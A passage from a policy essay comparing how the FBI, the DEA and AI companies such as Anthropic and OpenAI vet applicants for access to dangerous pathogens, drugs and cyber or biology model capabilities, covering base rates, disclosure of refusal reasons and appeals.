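From 2015 to 2023 the program refused between 10 and 30 people a year. It refused nobody for terrorism in either period in the table, but in the first period it refused one person as an agent of a foreign power.

The list may keep out more honest scientists than the low refusal rate suggests. Most applicants already work for a registered laboratory, and people the list disqualifies can read it and see that applying would be pointless. In the first period, applicants or their employers withdrew 1,080 requests, fifteen times the number the FBI refused. Many of those people had probably changed jobs, but some may have expected to fail. The figures also don't show whether anyone who was refused would have misused a pathogen.

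### The factors for drugs

The Controlled Substances Act gives the DEA a much more open question. The agency can refuse to register a doctor, pharmacy or researcher if the registration would be "inconsistent with the public interest", and it must consider

1. the recommendation of the state licensing board
2. the applicant's experience in dispensing controlled drugs or doing research with them
3. any convictions for making, distributing or dispensing them illegally
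4. the applicant's record of complying with drug laws
5. other conduct that may threaten public health and safety

The DEA can give each factor the weight it thinks appropriate and can refuse an applicant because of a single factor. Even if the health department approves the virologist's LSD experiment, the DEA can refuse her for past acts that would make her registration inconsistent with the public interest.

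Suppose two researchers each lose track of a small quantity of LSD. One reports it, finds the mistake in the logbook and changes how the lab records its stock. The other blames a student. The DEA generally expects people who have broken its rules to accept responsibility and show that they have fixed the problem, so it could let the first researcher continue and refuse the second, but the restricted person list does not allow for that distinction.

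However, the virologist can't be sure what the DEA will decide. "Other conduct" could mean nearly anything, and two officials could read the same file differently. She also needs more from the procedure than she would under the list. If the FBI says she has a felony conviction, a court record can settle that. But if the DEA says her record-keeping shows she can't be trusted, she needs to know which records it means and have a chance to explain them to someone who is prepared to change their mind.

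### What AI companies ask for

The FBI clears an applicant unless it finds a disqualifying fact. The AI programs mostly require applicants to produce evidence that they are legitimate. A young researcher with no record of any kind will therefore pass the FBI's check but may be turned down by an AI company.

Anthropic asks individuals applying for Defense Access, its lowest cyber tier, for a government photo ID, a description of the security work and sometimes a live selfie. Red Team Access requires much more evidence, and the kind depends on who is applying. A testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential can qualify if it has been in business for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and can document a recent job.

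Anthropic requires a company with its own red team to prove it has a serious security program, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate. The company's testers need certifications, published work or a redacted test report. All Red Team applicants must also attest to security controls, including background checks on staff. Anthropic warns that meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its staff still exercise judgement even when an applicant satisfies them all.

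OpenAI puts more weight on the institution in its biology program. It checks that the research fits the institution's mission and asks about misconduct policies, ways to report wrongdoing, and controls against insider threats, including a named person who oversees use of the program.

Each requirement gives the company some useful information and also excludes some honest people:

| Requirement | What it helps to show | Honest people it can exclude |
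|---|---|---|
| Government photo ID | The applicant is a real, named person | People without an accepted document, or whose valid document fails the check without explanation |
| Registered organisation | Somebody else is accountable for the work | Independent researchers, informal open-source groups |
| Certified testers | Professional competence | Self-taught testers, some one-person firms |
| Published work | A history in the field | Newcomers, and people whose employers keep findings secret |
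| Audited security program | Outsiders can't easily steal the access | Small firms that can't afford the audit |
| Purpose that fits the institution's mission | The project is plausible | Researchers moving into a new field |

Independent security researchers lose the most, because Anthropic doesn't let them apply for anything above Defense Access. A freelancer might get around this by forming a company and earning a CVE credit in its name, though this wouldn't make them more trustworthy. Anthropic has some reason to prefer organisations, since a company has a legal address, contracts and usually a manager who can be held to account. But credential requirements stop impulsive or poor attackers better than patient ones. It is easier for a foreign intelligence service than for most students to register a company, hire two certified testers and wait a year.

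Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test the critical systems and describe the work that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify. While Anthropic and the US government review an application, the applicant gets any lower tier it qualifies for. Anthropic's program page doesn't explain what the officials check or whether they can veto an applicant, so applicants can prepare for the published requirements but can only guess what would worry the officials.

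### Matching the evidence to the danger

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose a more systematic way to decide how much evidence to ask for. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework covers specialised tools, such as models that predict how a mutation will change a virus, and sorts them into four risk levels. A model that predicts whether two proteins will bind is at level 1, while one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data is at level 4.

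The requirements also depend on whether users download the model or only send requests to it over the internet, because a developer can monitor requests but can't retrieve a downloaded copy.

| Risk of the tool | Who may send requests | Who may download the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |
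| 4, high | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it |

To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer checks an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must also give a reason, the developer confirms her identity more carefully, perhaps with a video call, and looks for signs that she belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. For a specific project, it checks grant documents or institutional oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows about the work.

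The virologist would easily pass all of these checks, but Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, especially in the Global South. Their framework therefore accepts substitutes. Someone without a university email address can point to membership of a relevant group, and someone without publications can offer a reasonable explanation. One of the experts they interviewed wanted a person, rather than software, to assess this evidence.

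This flexibility makes the test fairer to a biologist at a new laboratory in Lagos, but an impostor can also give a reasonable explanation. Developers would have to decide how many impostors they can tolerate at each level. The framework at least lets them be lenient where mistakes do little harm, whereas the restricted person list applies equally to Ebola and to a plant disease.

Eligibility rules have no effect on a model that anyone can download, and many developers may never use the managed access framework. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, praises the framework but points out that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing code and models openly. The writer doubts that managed access will catch on in the academic laboratories that develop most of the latest models.

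### Why most refused applicants are honest

Suppose that 100,000 people apply to an access program and 10 of them are malicious. The company's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the others. It therefore catches 9 of the 10 and refuses 2% of 99,990, or about 2,000 honest people. The chance that a refused applicant is malicious is

9 ÷ (9 + 2,000) ≈ 0.45%

or about one in 220. Catching the tenth attacker would raise this only to 0.5%. The result is so low because there are so few malicious applicants to begin with, and statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Even if the company cut its wrongful refusals to 0.1%, it would still refuse 100 honest people to catch 9 attackers.

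The check may still be worth having. If each wrongful refusal costs a researcher $20,000, as in the earlier appeals example, 2,000 of them cost $40 million. Stopping 9 attackers justifies that cost if they would have done an average of more than about $4.4 million of harm each. That seems plausible for someone who wants help with a pandemic virus, but much less so for someone who wants help with ordinary malware.

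The base rate matters more for how the company treats the applicants it refuses. Staff who assume a refused applicant is probably an attacker will be wrong more than 99% of the time, and naming her to other companies as a suspect would be worse than refusing her.

The company could improve this with little extra work by using the check only to decide which applications need a closer look. Suppose a second reviewer clears 95% of the honest people flagged and 10% of the malicious ones. The company would then refuse about 100 honest people and 8 attackers, and would closely review only about 2,000 applications. This works only if the reviewer gets new evidence, for example by phoning the virologist's department. A reviewer who looks at the same faulty database match will probably make the same mistake.

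A company can estimate its wrongful refusals by investigating a random sample of the people it turned down. It can't measure the 90% this way, because it will know of very few real attackers and won't know about the ones it missed.

### Bruce Ivins, an approved insider

Some attackers pass every check because they don't yet intend to attack when they apply, or because nothing in their records suggests that they do. Bruce Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for the US Army at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him with sending the 2001 anthrax letters. In February 2010 the Justice Department formally concluded that Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

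If so, he would have met almost any standard that AI companies now use. He worked at an established institution and had a long publication record and a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. The FBI's checks on laboratory staff didn't yet exist in 2001, but they probably wouldn't have stopped him either. He was an American citizen with no felony conviction, and he wasn't involuntarily committed for psychiatric treatment until 2008.

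A federal judge had a panel of experts examine Ivins's psychiatric records. In 2011 the panel reported, according to CBS News, that he had a long history of mental illness that would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from access to anthrax. He had named one of his psychiatrists on disclosure forms, but the background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The panel wasn't entirely independent of the investigation, because its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, had been an FBI consultant on the case (ABC News, 2011).

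The evidence against Ivins is also weaker than the official conclusion suggests. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic tests were consistent with the spores having come from a flask Ivins kept, but did not prove that they had. In the Los Angeles Times' *Science in anthrax letter case comes under attack*, Paul Keim, a geneticist whose laboratory tested samples for the FBI, replied that the committee had affirmed the strength of the match. Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* describes a later report that also questioned the genetic evidence.

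PBS's *New Documents Cast Doubt on Federal Anthrax Case* adds that searches of Ivins's home and car found no spores and that the FBI never proved he mailed the letters. Prosecutors had emphasized his late nights in a secure laboratory shortly before the attacks, but ProPublica's *Despite Evidence of FBI Bungling, New Probe Into Anthrax Killings Unlikely* describes records showing that he had worked similar hours in other laboratories there in earlier months. However, ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins* acknowledges that much of the case is unchallenged, including the finding that the letters were mailed near an office of a college sorority he had been obsessed with for decades.

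The same investigation shows the danger of refusing people on suspicion. Before the FBI focused on Ivins, it spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick. The government later cleared Hatfill and paid a settlement worth more than $5 million. While he was under suspicion, officials could have used the "reasonably suspected" ground to deny him access to select agents.

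In 2009, before the panel reported, the US government considered extending personnel reliability programs to everyone who works with select agents. These programs, which the military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons, combine medical and psychological screening with continued monitoring by supervisors. Supporters argued that a records check every few years can't detect a trusted scientist who becomes unstable. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended against a national program that year. It found little evidence that such measures can identify insiders who will become a threat, and it worried about the burden on research.

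The panel's findings about Ivins gave supporters a better argument, because the warning signs were in files that nobody had read. But about a fifth of American adults have a mental illness in any given year, and hardly any of them attack anyone. If a rule excluded scientists with a psychiatric history, almost everyone it excluded would be harmless, and it would encourage scientists to avoid treatment or lie about it. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), the panel didn't try to construct a profile of a bioterrorist, and none of its members believed that such a profile exists.

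The government eventually compromised by requiring suitability assessments only for Tier 1 agents, which now include Nipah, and leaving the assessments to employers. Laboratories with these agents must also have procedures for staff to report concerns about themselves or their colleagues. For unescorted access to smallpox, the government also requires a Top Secret clearance.

OpenAI's demand for reporting channels and a named overseer follows similar reasoning. That reasoning is also the best argument for favouring institutions over individuals, because an independent researcher usually has no colleagues who would notice that something was wrong. However, Ivins had colleagues for more than twenty years. Unlike Fort Detrick, an AI company can also look for warning signs in what each user asks the model to do.

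## Notice and reasons for refusal

Denial transparency is how much a decision-maker tells refused applicants and the public about its refusals. An organisation may provide some of this information and withhold the rest. It can give notice, which means telling a virologist that it has turned her down, so that she can stop waiting. It can give reasons, so that she can correct a mistake or send whatever is missing. It can also publish how many people it refuses and on what grounds. These figures could show that it rejects far more applicants with foreign passports than with American ones, which she couldn't learn from her own refusal, but she would still need reasons to learn that it had misread her passport.

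### Refusals of pathogens and drugs

Before the DEA can refuse the virologist's LSD registration, it must send her an order to show cause, a formal notice inviting her to explain why it shouldn't refuse. The regulation in FindLaw's *Order to show cause* requires the order to state the legal basis for the refusal and summarise the facts and law behind it. The order also sets a hearing date at least 30 days after she receives it, according to Chan Robles's online copy of the rule.

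Suppose the DEA, in its order, accuses a researcher of leaving a revoked state licence off her application. She then knows what to dispute, and can send a letter from the state board showing that the licence expired and was not revoked. If the DEA had told her only that registering her was against the public interest, she might have spent the month collecting references instead.

A researcher who receives a DEA order to show cause has to act quickly. Under a DEA (2022) rule, if she doesn't request a hearing in time, she is in default and the agency can decide without one. If she does request one, she must answer each factual allegation, and the DEA treats any she doesn't deny as admitted. Hull (2025), in *What To Do When You Receive a DEA Order to Show Cause*, notes that the orders often arrive without warning. These rules help only people who receive an order. The DEA, for example, left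 marijuana growers' applications unanswered for years, partly because of a legal opinion that it kept secret.

The DEA publishes its final decisions with the findings behind them. In a 2008 case, it wrote out findings from its investigative file even though the practitioner had never asked for a hearing. Publication lets outsiders check whether the agency treats similar people alike, but it puts the accusations online under the person's name.

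The law on select agents handles privacy better. When the government refuses someone after an FBI check, the 2002 act requires it to tell the laboratory the result and the individual the reasons. The virologist's employer learns that she can't work with Nipah, and she can decide whether to tell them it was because of an old conviction. Most of these refusals rest on the list of restricted persons, so a few words are usually enough to explain them.

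### What AI companies tell applicants

Anthropic emails applicants to its cyber program a decision or a request for more information. The current program page invites refused applicants to reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but Anthropic doesn't promise to tell them which evidence was weak. An earlier version, from October, listed five considerations that the current page omits: the organisation's main work, whether Anthropic could verify it, the legal environment where it operates, whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, and the tier. The list would have helped a firm decide whether to apply, but a refused firm would still have had to guess which of the five applied to it.

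Successful applicants receive more information than refused ones. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one company received in September, identifies the accounts whose safeguards Anthropic had adjusted and includes a reference number and a form for reporting wrongly blocked requests. A refusal email could also include a reference number.

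If an individual loses Daybreak access because of a lapsed subscription or a missing security key, OpenAI identifies the requirement in its notice. If identity verification fails, however, OpenAI says its support staff can't give details of the checks. In August it also ruled out retries and appeals, but it now allows another attempt if the website offers one.

The usual refusal message is "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time." It combines two problems with different remedies, so applicants can't tell whether to retake a blurry passport photo or open a different kind of account.

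Several applicants have described on OpenAI's community forum what happened next. These are their own accounts, and OpenAI's side appears only in brief replies.

One user saved a log of the traffic between the browser and OpenAI's servers. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, the log showed the account as eligible before and after the identity check, but the verification as "failed". The user asked only whether OpenAI had correctly recorded the result from Persona, the company that checks the documents, and didn't ask for the reason. Support staff reportedly kept replying that they couldn't override results or disclose reasons.

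In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user describes losing access in July and being notified that the reason was a lapsed subscription. The user subscribed again and submitted the same identity documents that OpenAI had accepted before, but verification failed and nobody would say why. In August, OpenAI removed some people's access through what it acknowledged was its own technical error and told them to reapply. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one of them reports that the new application failed and that support called the result "definitive".

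Applicants who get no explanation guess at the reason. One user had heard that OpenAI rejects new accounts. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* suggests that the cause may have been applying for the wrong kind of access, and mentions a colleague who got through after a few tries on different devices. Honest applicants who keep resubmitting documents from different devices look rather like fraudsters, so withholding reasons may make OpenAI's screening harder.

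Unhappy customers write most of these posts, and some of them may have failed for good reasons, so the posts aren't a good measure of how often OpenAI makes mistakes. But they show that an applicant can still be unable to tell a software fault from a finding against them after weeks of correspondence.

OpenAI is more open about a similar identity check for organisations that use its models through its API. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists common reasons for failure. When forum user ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture of an ID, a staff member confirmed that this can cause a rejection, even though the answer also slightly helps forgers.

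### Is silence safer?

The worry that explanations help attackers, raised earlier, rests on five premises:

1. Some applicants are attackers.
2. A reason tells an attacker which part of the application failed.
3. The attacker can fix that part and apply again.
4. The company won't recognise the second application.
5. The attackers who get in this way do more harm than the reasons would save honest applicants.

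The first premise is surely true of a program that unlocks exploit development. The second is weak when the reason for refusal is routine, such as an unconfirmed employer, but an impostor who is told that her application shared a device with six others knows what to change. The third depends on why the application failed. A forger can replace a document in a day but can't so easily acquire a public record of finding vulnerabilities. The fourth is true of an intelligence service that can supply new people, but much less so of a lone criminal whose face and passport the company has on file.

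The fifth can be tested with the earlier example, in which a check refused 9 attackers and about 2,000 honest people, each of whom lost $20,000 of work. Suppose that reasons would let half of the honest people fix the problem. That saves 1,000 × $20,000 = $20 million. Suppose also that reasons give each refused attacker an extra one-in-ten chance of getting in, which admits 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 attackers on average. Silence is then worthwhile only if an admitted attacker does more than

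$20 million ÷ 0.9 ≈ $22 million

of harm on average. Someone seeking help with a pandemic virus might well do that much, but most people seeking help with malware would not. If the reason is one that helps attackers very little, and raises their chance by only one in a thousand, the threshold rises to about $2.2 billion. A company should therefore decide which reasons to withhold, and it doesn't have to adopt silence for a whole program.

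Withholding reasons also doesn't stop a patient attacker from learning how to get approved. Someone with twenty false identities can change one detail at a time and see which applications succeed. The virologist has only one identity, so she can't do the same.

Some evidence is secret because it came from an informant, an intelligence agency or a live investigation. This is a good reason to withhold that evidence from the researcher, but it doesn't justify hiding the refusal or any grounds that don't depend on that evidence.

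### What governments disclose to suspected enemies

The No Fly List bars people from commercial flights if the US government suspects them of being terrorist threats. Some passengers have reportedly been stopped because their names resembled a name on the list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List*. Until 2015, a traveller turned away at the airport could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, which replied without confirming or denying that the person was on the list.

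A group of travellers sued, and Judge Anna Brown ruled in *Latif v. Holder* (*Opinion and Order*, 2014) that this procedure violated due process. The government then told several of the plaintiffs that they weren't on the list. It also created a new procedure, which first tells a listed traveller that she is on the list. If she asks for more, the government tells her which criterion it applied and sometimes gives her an unclassified summary of the supporting information, and she can reply.

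Four American citizens who remained on the list challenged the new procedure. Three had received fairly detailed allegations, such as training with militants in Somalia. The fourth learned only that the government had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his travel to Yemen in 2010. Judge Raymond Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the government may withhold a reason only if

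- the reason is classified and truly affects national security, and
- the government can't reasonably soften the unfairness, for example with an unclassified summary or by showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance.

Otherwise the traveller should get a full statement of reasons and, as a general rule, the unclassified evidence. The government must also explain to the court what it has withheld and why. The four men still lost, largely because they had received most of the reasons and hadn't shown that the rest would have changed the result. The ACLU's *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al* objects that the government still withholds its full reasons and any evidence in the travellers' favour.

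Foreign investment cases follow a similar principle. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near airspace that the Navy restricts for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews such purchases, ordered Ralls to stop work, and President Obama then ordered it to sell. Ralls had submitted a 25-page notice, answered questions and given a presentation, but the committee's orders disclosed neither the threat nor the evidence for it, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014).

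Ralls therefore had to defend itself without knowing what officials objected to. If they were worried about turbines near the airspace, it could point out that other foreign-owned turbines already stood nearby. If they were worried about its owners, that answer was useless. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), the court held that Ralls should have access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* emphasises that the ruling is narrow. Ralls got no right to see classified evidence or to contest the President's judgement about national security. Ralls also already owned the projects, whereas an applicant to an AI program does not yet have a legally protected interest to lose.

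Clearance applicants also get reasons, although *Egan* gives courts little power over the outcome. After *Greene*, President Eisenhower ordered in 1960 that contractors' employees receive a written statement of reasons as detailed as national security permits. A statement about unpaid debts typically lists each creditor and amount, so the employee can show, for example, that a debt belongs to a former spouse. Under President Clinton's 1995 order on clearances, an agency can withhold a required procedure only if its head or principal deputy personally certifies that providing it would reveal classified information. The Defense Department also publishes decisions in contractors' cases with the names removed, which avoids the harm caused by the DEA's publications.

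The Commerce Department's export rules come closest to what an AI company needs. Some applicants for export licences are fronts for foreign militaries, yet when the department intends to deny a licence it sends a letter with

- the legal basis
- the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow
- any changes to the application that would lead it to reconsider
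- the name of an official who can discuss the case

The applicant has 20 days to reply before the denial takes effect. Similarly, an AI company could tell the virologist that it would approve her viral entry project if she dropped one set of experiments.

OpenAI gives a security researcher who fails verification less explanation than the US government gives an American citizen it bars from flying as a suspected terrorist. There are reasons for the difference. Being barred from flying is a greater loss than being denied Daybreak, and a company that processes applications at low cost can't write a legal brief for each one. But these government systems face more dangerous adversaries than most access programs do, and their officials still found grounds they could disclose.

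### A ladder of disclosure

The amount a company discloses can rise in steps:

1. No notice. The applicant hears nothing, or the company quietly changes what she can do.
2. Notice alone. She learns that the company has refused her.
3. A reason code. The company picks a reason from a published list, such as "employer not confirmed".
4. A summary. Staff describe the relevant facts in a few sentences, as the DEA does in an order to show cause.
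5. The evidence. She sees the records themselves, apart from the sensitive ones.
6. The full file. She, or a representative cleared to see it, sees everything.

Giving a reason code takes little work, because the person or software refusing the request already has a reason. OpenAI returns the code cyber_policy when its safeguards stop some requests from programmers. But the code must be specific enough to use. US lending rules don't allow a bank to explain a refusal by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and "ineligible at this time" is no more helpful.

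How far up the ladder a company should go depends on why it refused:

| Ground of refusal | Suitable disclosure | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant doesn't meet a published condition | Reason code | The condition is already public |
| Staff couldn't confirm a document or an employer | Summary that identifies it | An honest applicant can fix it, and an impostor learns little |
| A criminal record or sanctions list appears to match | The record itself | It may belong to somebody else |
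| Staff consider the project too dangerous | Summary, with any changes that would make it acceptable | The applicant can redesign the project |
| The application shows signs of fraud | Broad code for the applicant, full file for an independent reviewer | The details would show a forger what to change |
| An intelligence agency supplied the information | Notice, and any summary that officials allow | The company can't release the agency's secrets |
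| Police are investigating the applicant | No notice until a fixed date | A warning could ruin the investigation |

A summary of why a project is too dangerous shouldn't point out a dangerous step that the applicant had missed. When the government refuses access, the company can only pass on the reasons it received, and the Commerce Department gave no explanation with its June 2026 directive.

The broad code for fraud reveals the company's suspicion if every other refused applicant gets a precise reason. An attacker gains little from this, because the refusal already suggested that something looked wrong. But an honest applicant whom the software mistook for a fraudster still can't answer evidence she hasn't seen, so she needs someone else to review it for her.

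### Published figures on refusals

In 2018 a group of academics and civil-liberties organisations wrote the Santa Clara Principles on how social media companies remove posts and suspend accounts. The principles call on companies to publish the numbers of removals and suspensions, notify each affected user with a reason, and offer an appeal. A 2021 revision calls for more detail, including how many appeals succeed and how much of the moderation is automated. Social media companies also have adversaries, such as spammers, who study the rules to evade them, but several still publish figures regularly.

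Of the two older vetting systems, the Federal Select Agent Program reports each year how many people it refused in each category, and the DEA publishes individual decisions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the number of applications or refusals on its program pages, so outsiders rely on anecdotes, which differ. A website by yurukusa (2026), unaffiliated with Anthropic, claimed in June that the company's cyber program often refused individual developers automatically. Several of the people who complained about OpenAI on its forum said that Anthropic had approved them without trouble. Both accounts may be right, and a table with a dozen numbers would show how common each experience is.

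Figures can also expose faults that no single applicant could find. A Russian citizen who has lived in Estonia since birth wrote on OpenAI's forum that the identity check rejected every photo of an Estonian residence permit, in different light and from different angles. The applicant couldn't tell whether the photos were bad or the software couldn't read that kind of card. If OpenAI counted failures by document type, its staff could tell at once, and a sudden jump in all failures would reveal a fault like the one in August.

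A company would have to say whether it counts people or attempts. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 900 pass on the first attempt, and the other 100 each fail four times. The company has refused 10% of the people but about 31% of the attempts (400 of 1,300). It would also have to say how it counts unfinished applications. If a website keeps asking someone to "retry" and never refuses her, she may not appear among the refusals, just as the 1,080 withdrawn requests didn't appear among the FBI's.

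Useful figures would cover how many people applied, were approved, were refused on each ground, and withdrew or gave up, with separate totals for each tier and for individuals and organisations. An attacker could learn from a monthly count of fraud refusals, because a drop after a new forgery technique appeared would suggest that the technique worked. A company could avoid this by combining fraud and intelligence refusals into one annual total.

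## Appeals and independent review

Suppose an AI company's software links a virologist to a fraud ring because she applied from a shared library computer. The company refuses her and gives only a broad reason. If she applies again from her own computer, the software may find the old link and refuse her again. She needs a person who can look at the evidence, hear her explanation and overrule the software.

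An appeal that can do this has six parts:

1. a new decider, who didn't make the first decision and doesn't answer to whoever did
2. a chance to add evidence
3. the power to reverse the refusal
4. a deadline, for the decider as well as for the applicant
5. a written record of the evidence and the reasons
6. a route to a court, or to some other body outside the organisation

Reapplying differs from appealing because the organisation makes a fresh decision, usually with the same staff, software and rules, without asking whether the first one was wrong. This works well for an applicant who left out a certificate, but does little for one who was wrongly matched to a criminal in a database, because the database hasn't changed. Customer support staff may be quick and sympathetic, but they generally can't change the result.

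### Joseph Poett's appeal

If the government refuses the virologist access to Nipah virus, she has 180 days to appeal in writing to the health secretary, according to eCFR's *Administrative review*. A university refused a registration has only 30 days. The regulation sets no deadline for the secretary's decision, which is final within the government. After that decision, the applicant can go to court.

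The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* lets the secretary consider evidence without showing it to the applicant if disclosure could compromise national security or an investigation. A judge may also read such evidence privately. If the judge decides that the applicant should be able to respond to part of it, the government may delete sensitive details or substitute a summary.

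An appeal can't help someone who is in fact a restricted person, because the secretary must refuse them. But a person appealing can show that a conviction belongs to someone else or argue that a suspicion is unfounded.

Joseph Poett, a chemist at an Agriculture Department food safety laboratory, had to fight a suspicion of ties to terrorism after he applied for access to select agents in 2006. In 1992 he had written to the British ambassador to say he regretted his part in the Irish Northern Aid Committee (Noraid) because the money he helped raise might have reached the wrong hands. The FBI regarded Noraid as involved in terrorism and reported him as a restricted person, and the CDC refused him access.

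The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Poett v. United States* (2009) describes two mistakes in that refusal. The FBI had classed Poett as a restricted person for involvement with a violent organisation, which is only a ground for suspicion. It had also written only that he was involved, while the law covers people whom officials reasonably suspect of *knowing* involvement.

The refusal letter didn't name Noraid, so Poett had to guess what he was answering. He guessed correctly, and his lawyer pointed out both mistakes within weeks. The CDC then passed the appeal to the FBI, because the rules at the time (archived in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review*) sent any appeal based on an FBI finding back to the Justice Department. Eight months later the FBI stood by its finding. It told Poett that he hadn't shown an error about his "conviction status", although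 the case concerned an old letter, not a conviction. The CDC upheld the refusal. When he asked again, it corrected the category but refused him a third time.

In September 2009 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that she couldn't tell whether the FBI had ever suspected Poett of *knowing* involvement, and sent the case back for an answer. Less than three months later the FBI reported that it no longer suspected him, and he became eligible, more than three years after the first refusal (*Poett v. United States of America*, 2010).

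Poett's appeal had most of the six parts, but nobody new decided it. The FBI reviewed its own finding, and the CDC division that had refused him ruled on his objections. The court opinions mention no new evidence that would explain why the FBI changed its mind. Before that, an outsider had asked the FBI a precise question that it had to answer in writing.

He also had to pay his own legal fees. Kollar-Kotelly refused to award them in *Poett v. United States of America* (2012) because she had only asked for an explanation and had never ruled in his favour. Poett kept his job after a week of paid leave, but a postdoctoral researcher's two-year contract would have ended before the judge read the file.

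The government has since improved the rule by giving individuals the longer deadline and dropping the sentence that sent appeals back to the Justice Department. But the secretary still has to rely on the FBI for the facts behind a suspicion, so a refused scientist could face the same problem today.

### Drug hearings and the judges who left

The DEA promises researchers a much fuller appeal. After an order to show cause, the virologist can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who hears evidence and recommends a decision. Both sides call and question witnesses. The DEA must persuade the judge that registering her would be against the public interest, although applicants who want to manufacture Schedule I drugs carry the burden of proof themselves.

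The judge then sends findings to the DEA's head, the Administrator, who makes the final decision. According to the DEA's *Administrative Law Judges*, the Administrator takes advice from a lawyer who works for neither the judges nor the office that argues the agency's cases. The applicant can challenge the decision in a federal appeals court.

These hearings can change the outcome. The DEA proposed to deny registration to Shannon Wagner, a Wisconsin doctor, because federal health programs had excluded her. After a hearing, the judge recommended approval and the DEA agreed, according to PolicyRisk's *Wisconsin Doctor Regains DEA Registration After Exclusion Hearing Victory* (2025). But the DEA Administrator can reject a judge's recommendation, as happened in the case of Lyle Craker, a scientist who wanted to grow marijuana for research.

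Courts give the DEA wide discretion. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2026) rejected a man's request for a lighter penalty than losing his registration, because the DEA's choice of sanction gets "substantial deference". A court is therefore more likely to help an applicant if the agency misstated the law when refusing her, as it did with Poett, than if she thinks the agency judged her too harshly.

In January 2025 the DEA had three administrative law judges. By summer it had one, John Mulrooney, who retired on 1 August. *Effective August 1, DEA Will Have No Administrative Law Judges* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that he postponed every pending case indefinitely before he left, because no one else could hear them. The DEA's rules require an administrative law judge, so the agency had to hire one or borrow one from another agency.

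Seven months later, the DEA was in court against a pharmacy that had waited months for a hearing after an emergency suspension. Government lawyers agreed in open court that the agency still had no judge. Days later, they discovered that it had recently appointed an acting one, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Adya LLC v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration*. The DEA couldn't say when the pharmacy would get its hearing.

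By June 2026 a judge was sitting again, in the marijuana rescheduling case. DEA's *Preliminary Order* (2026) allowed each participant two witnesses and scheduled the whole hearing for 29 June to 15 July. The Administrator had chosen both the judge and the seven outside participants. All seven opposed the change, and the judge had come from the DEA's Office of Chief Counsel, which represents the government at these hearings, according to Cannabis Business Times' *DEA Names 7 Anti-Rescheduling Parties for Cannabis Hearing*. A researcher who was refused access could reasonably wonder whether a judge with that background would be fair, though a former agency lawyer can be.

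It is unclear how many of the postponed registration cases have since had a hearing. The DEA was still publishing final decisions on individual doctors and clinics in August and September 2026. Some of those decisions may have followed hearings that finished before the judges left, and others may involve people who never asked for a hearing, since the agency can rule against them without a judge.

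The delays caused by the shortage can help a dangerous doctor who is already registered. If the DEA wants to revoke a doctor's registration but sees no emergency, the doctor normally keeps it until the case ends. An applicant has to go without a registration while she waits. She also has a weaker constitutional argument. The judge in the pharmacy's case found that the pharmacy probably had a protected interest in the registration it already held, and distinguished an older decision that had denied such an interest to an applicant.

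### What an appeal is worth when nobody hears it

In the earlier example, an appeal cost $300 and saved an average of $800 of lost work. Suppose the researcher loses that work evenly over a year. An appeal that takes *t* months can save only the part she hasn't yet lost, so its average gain is

$800 × (1 − *t*/12)

The gain from an appeal is $600 if it takes three months. If it takes nine months, the gain is $200, which is less than the appeal costs. The gain equals the cost at seven and a half months, and Poett's first appeal took just over eight.

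If there is no judge to hold hearings, the right to a hearing doesn't help an applicant and can even leave her worse off. Federal appeals courts review the DEA's final decisions. An applicant who asks for a hearing that never takes place has no final decision to appeal, while one whom the agency refuses outright could at least go to court. Until the agency acts, the waiting applicant can sue only over the delay.

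### Who can fire the judge

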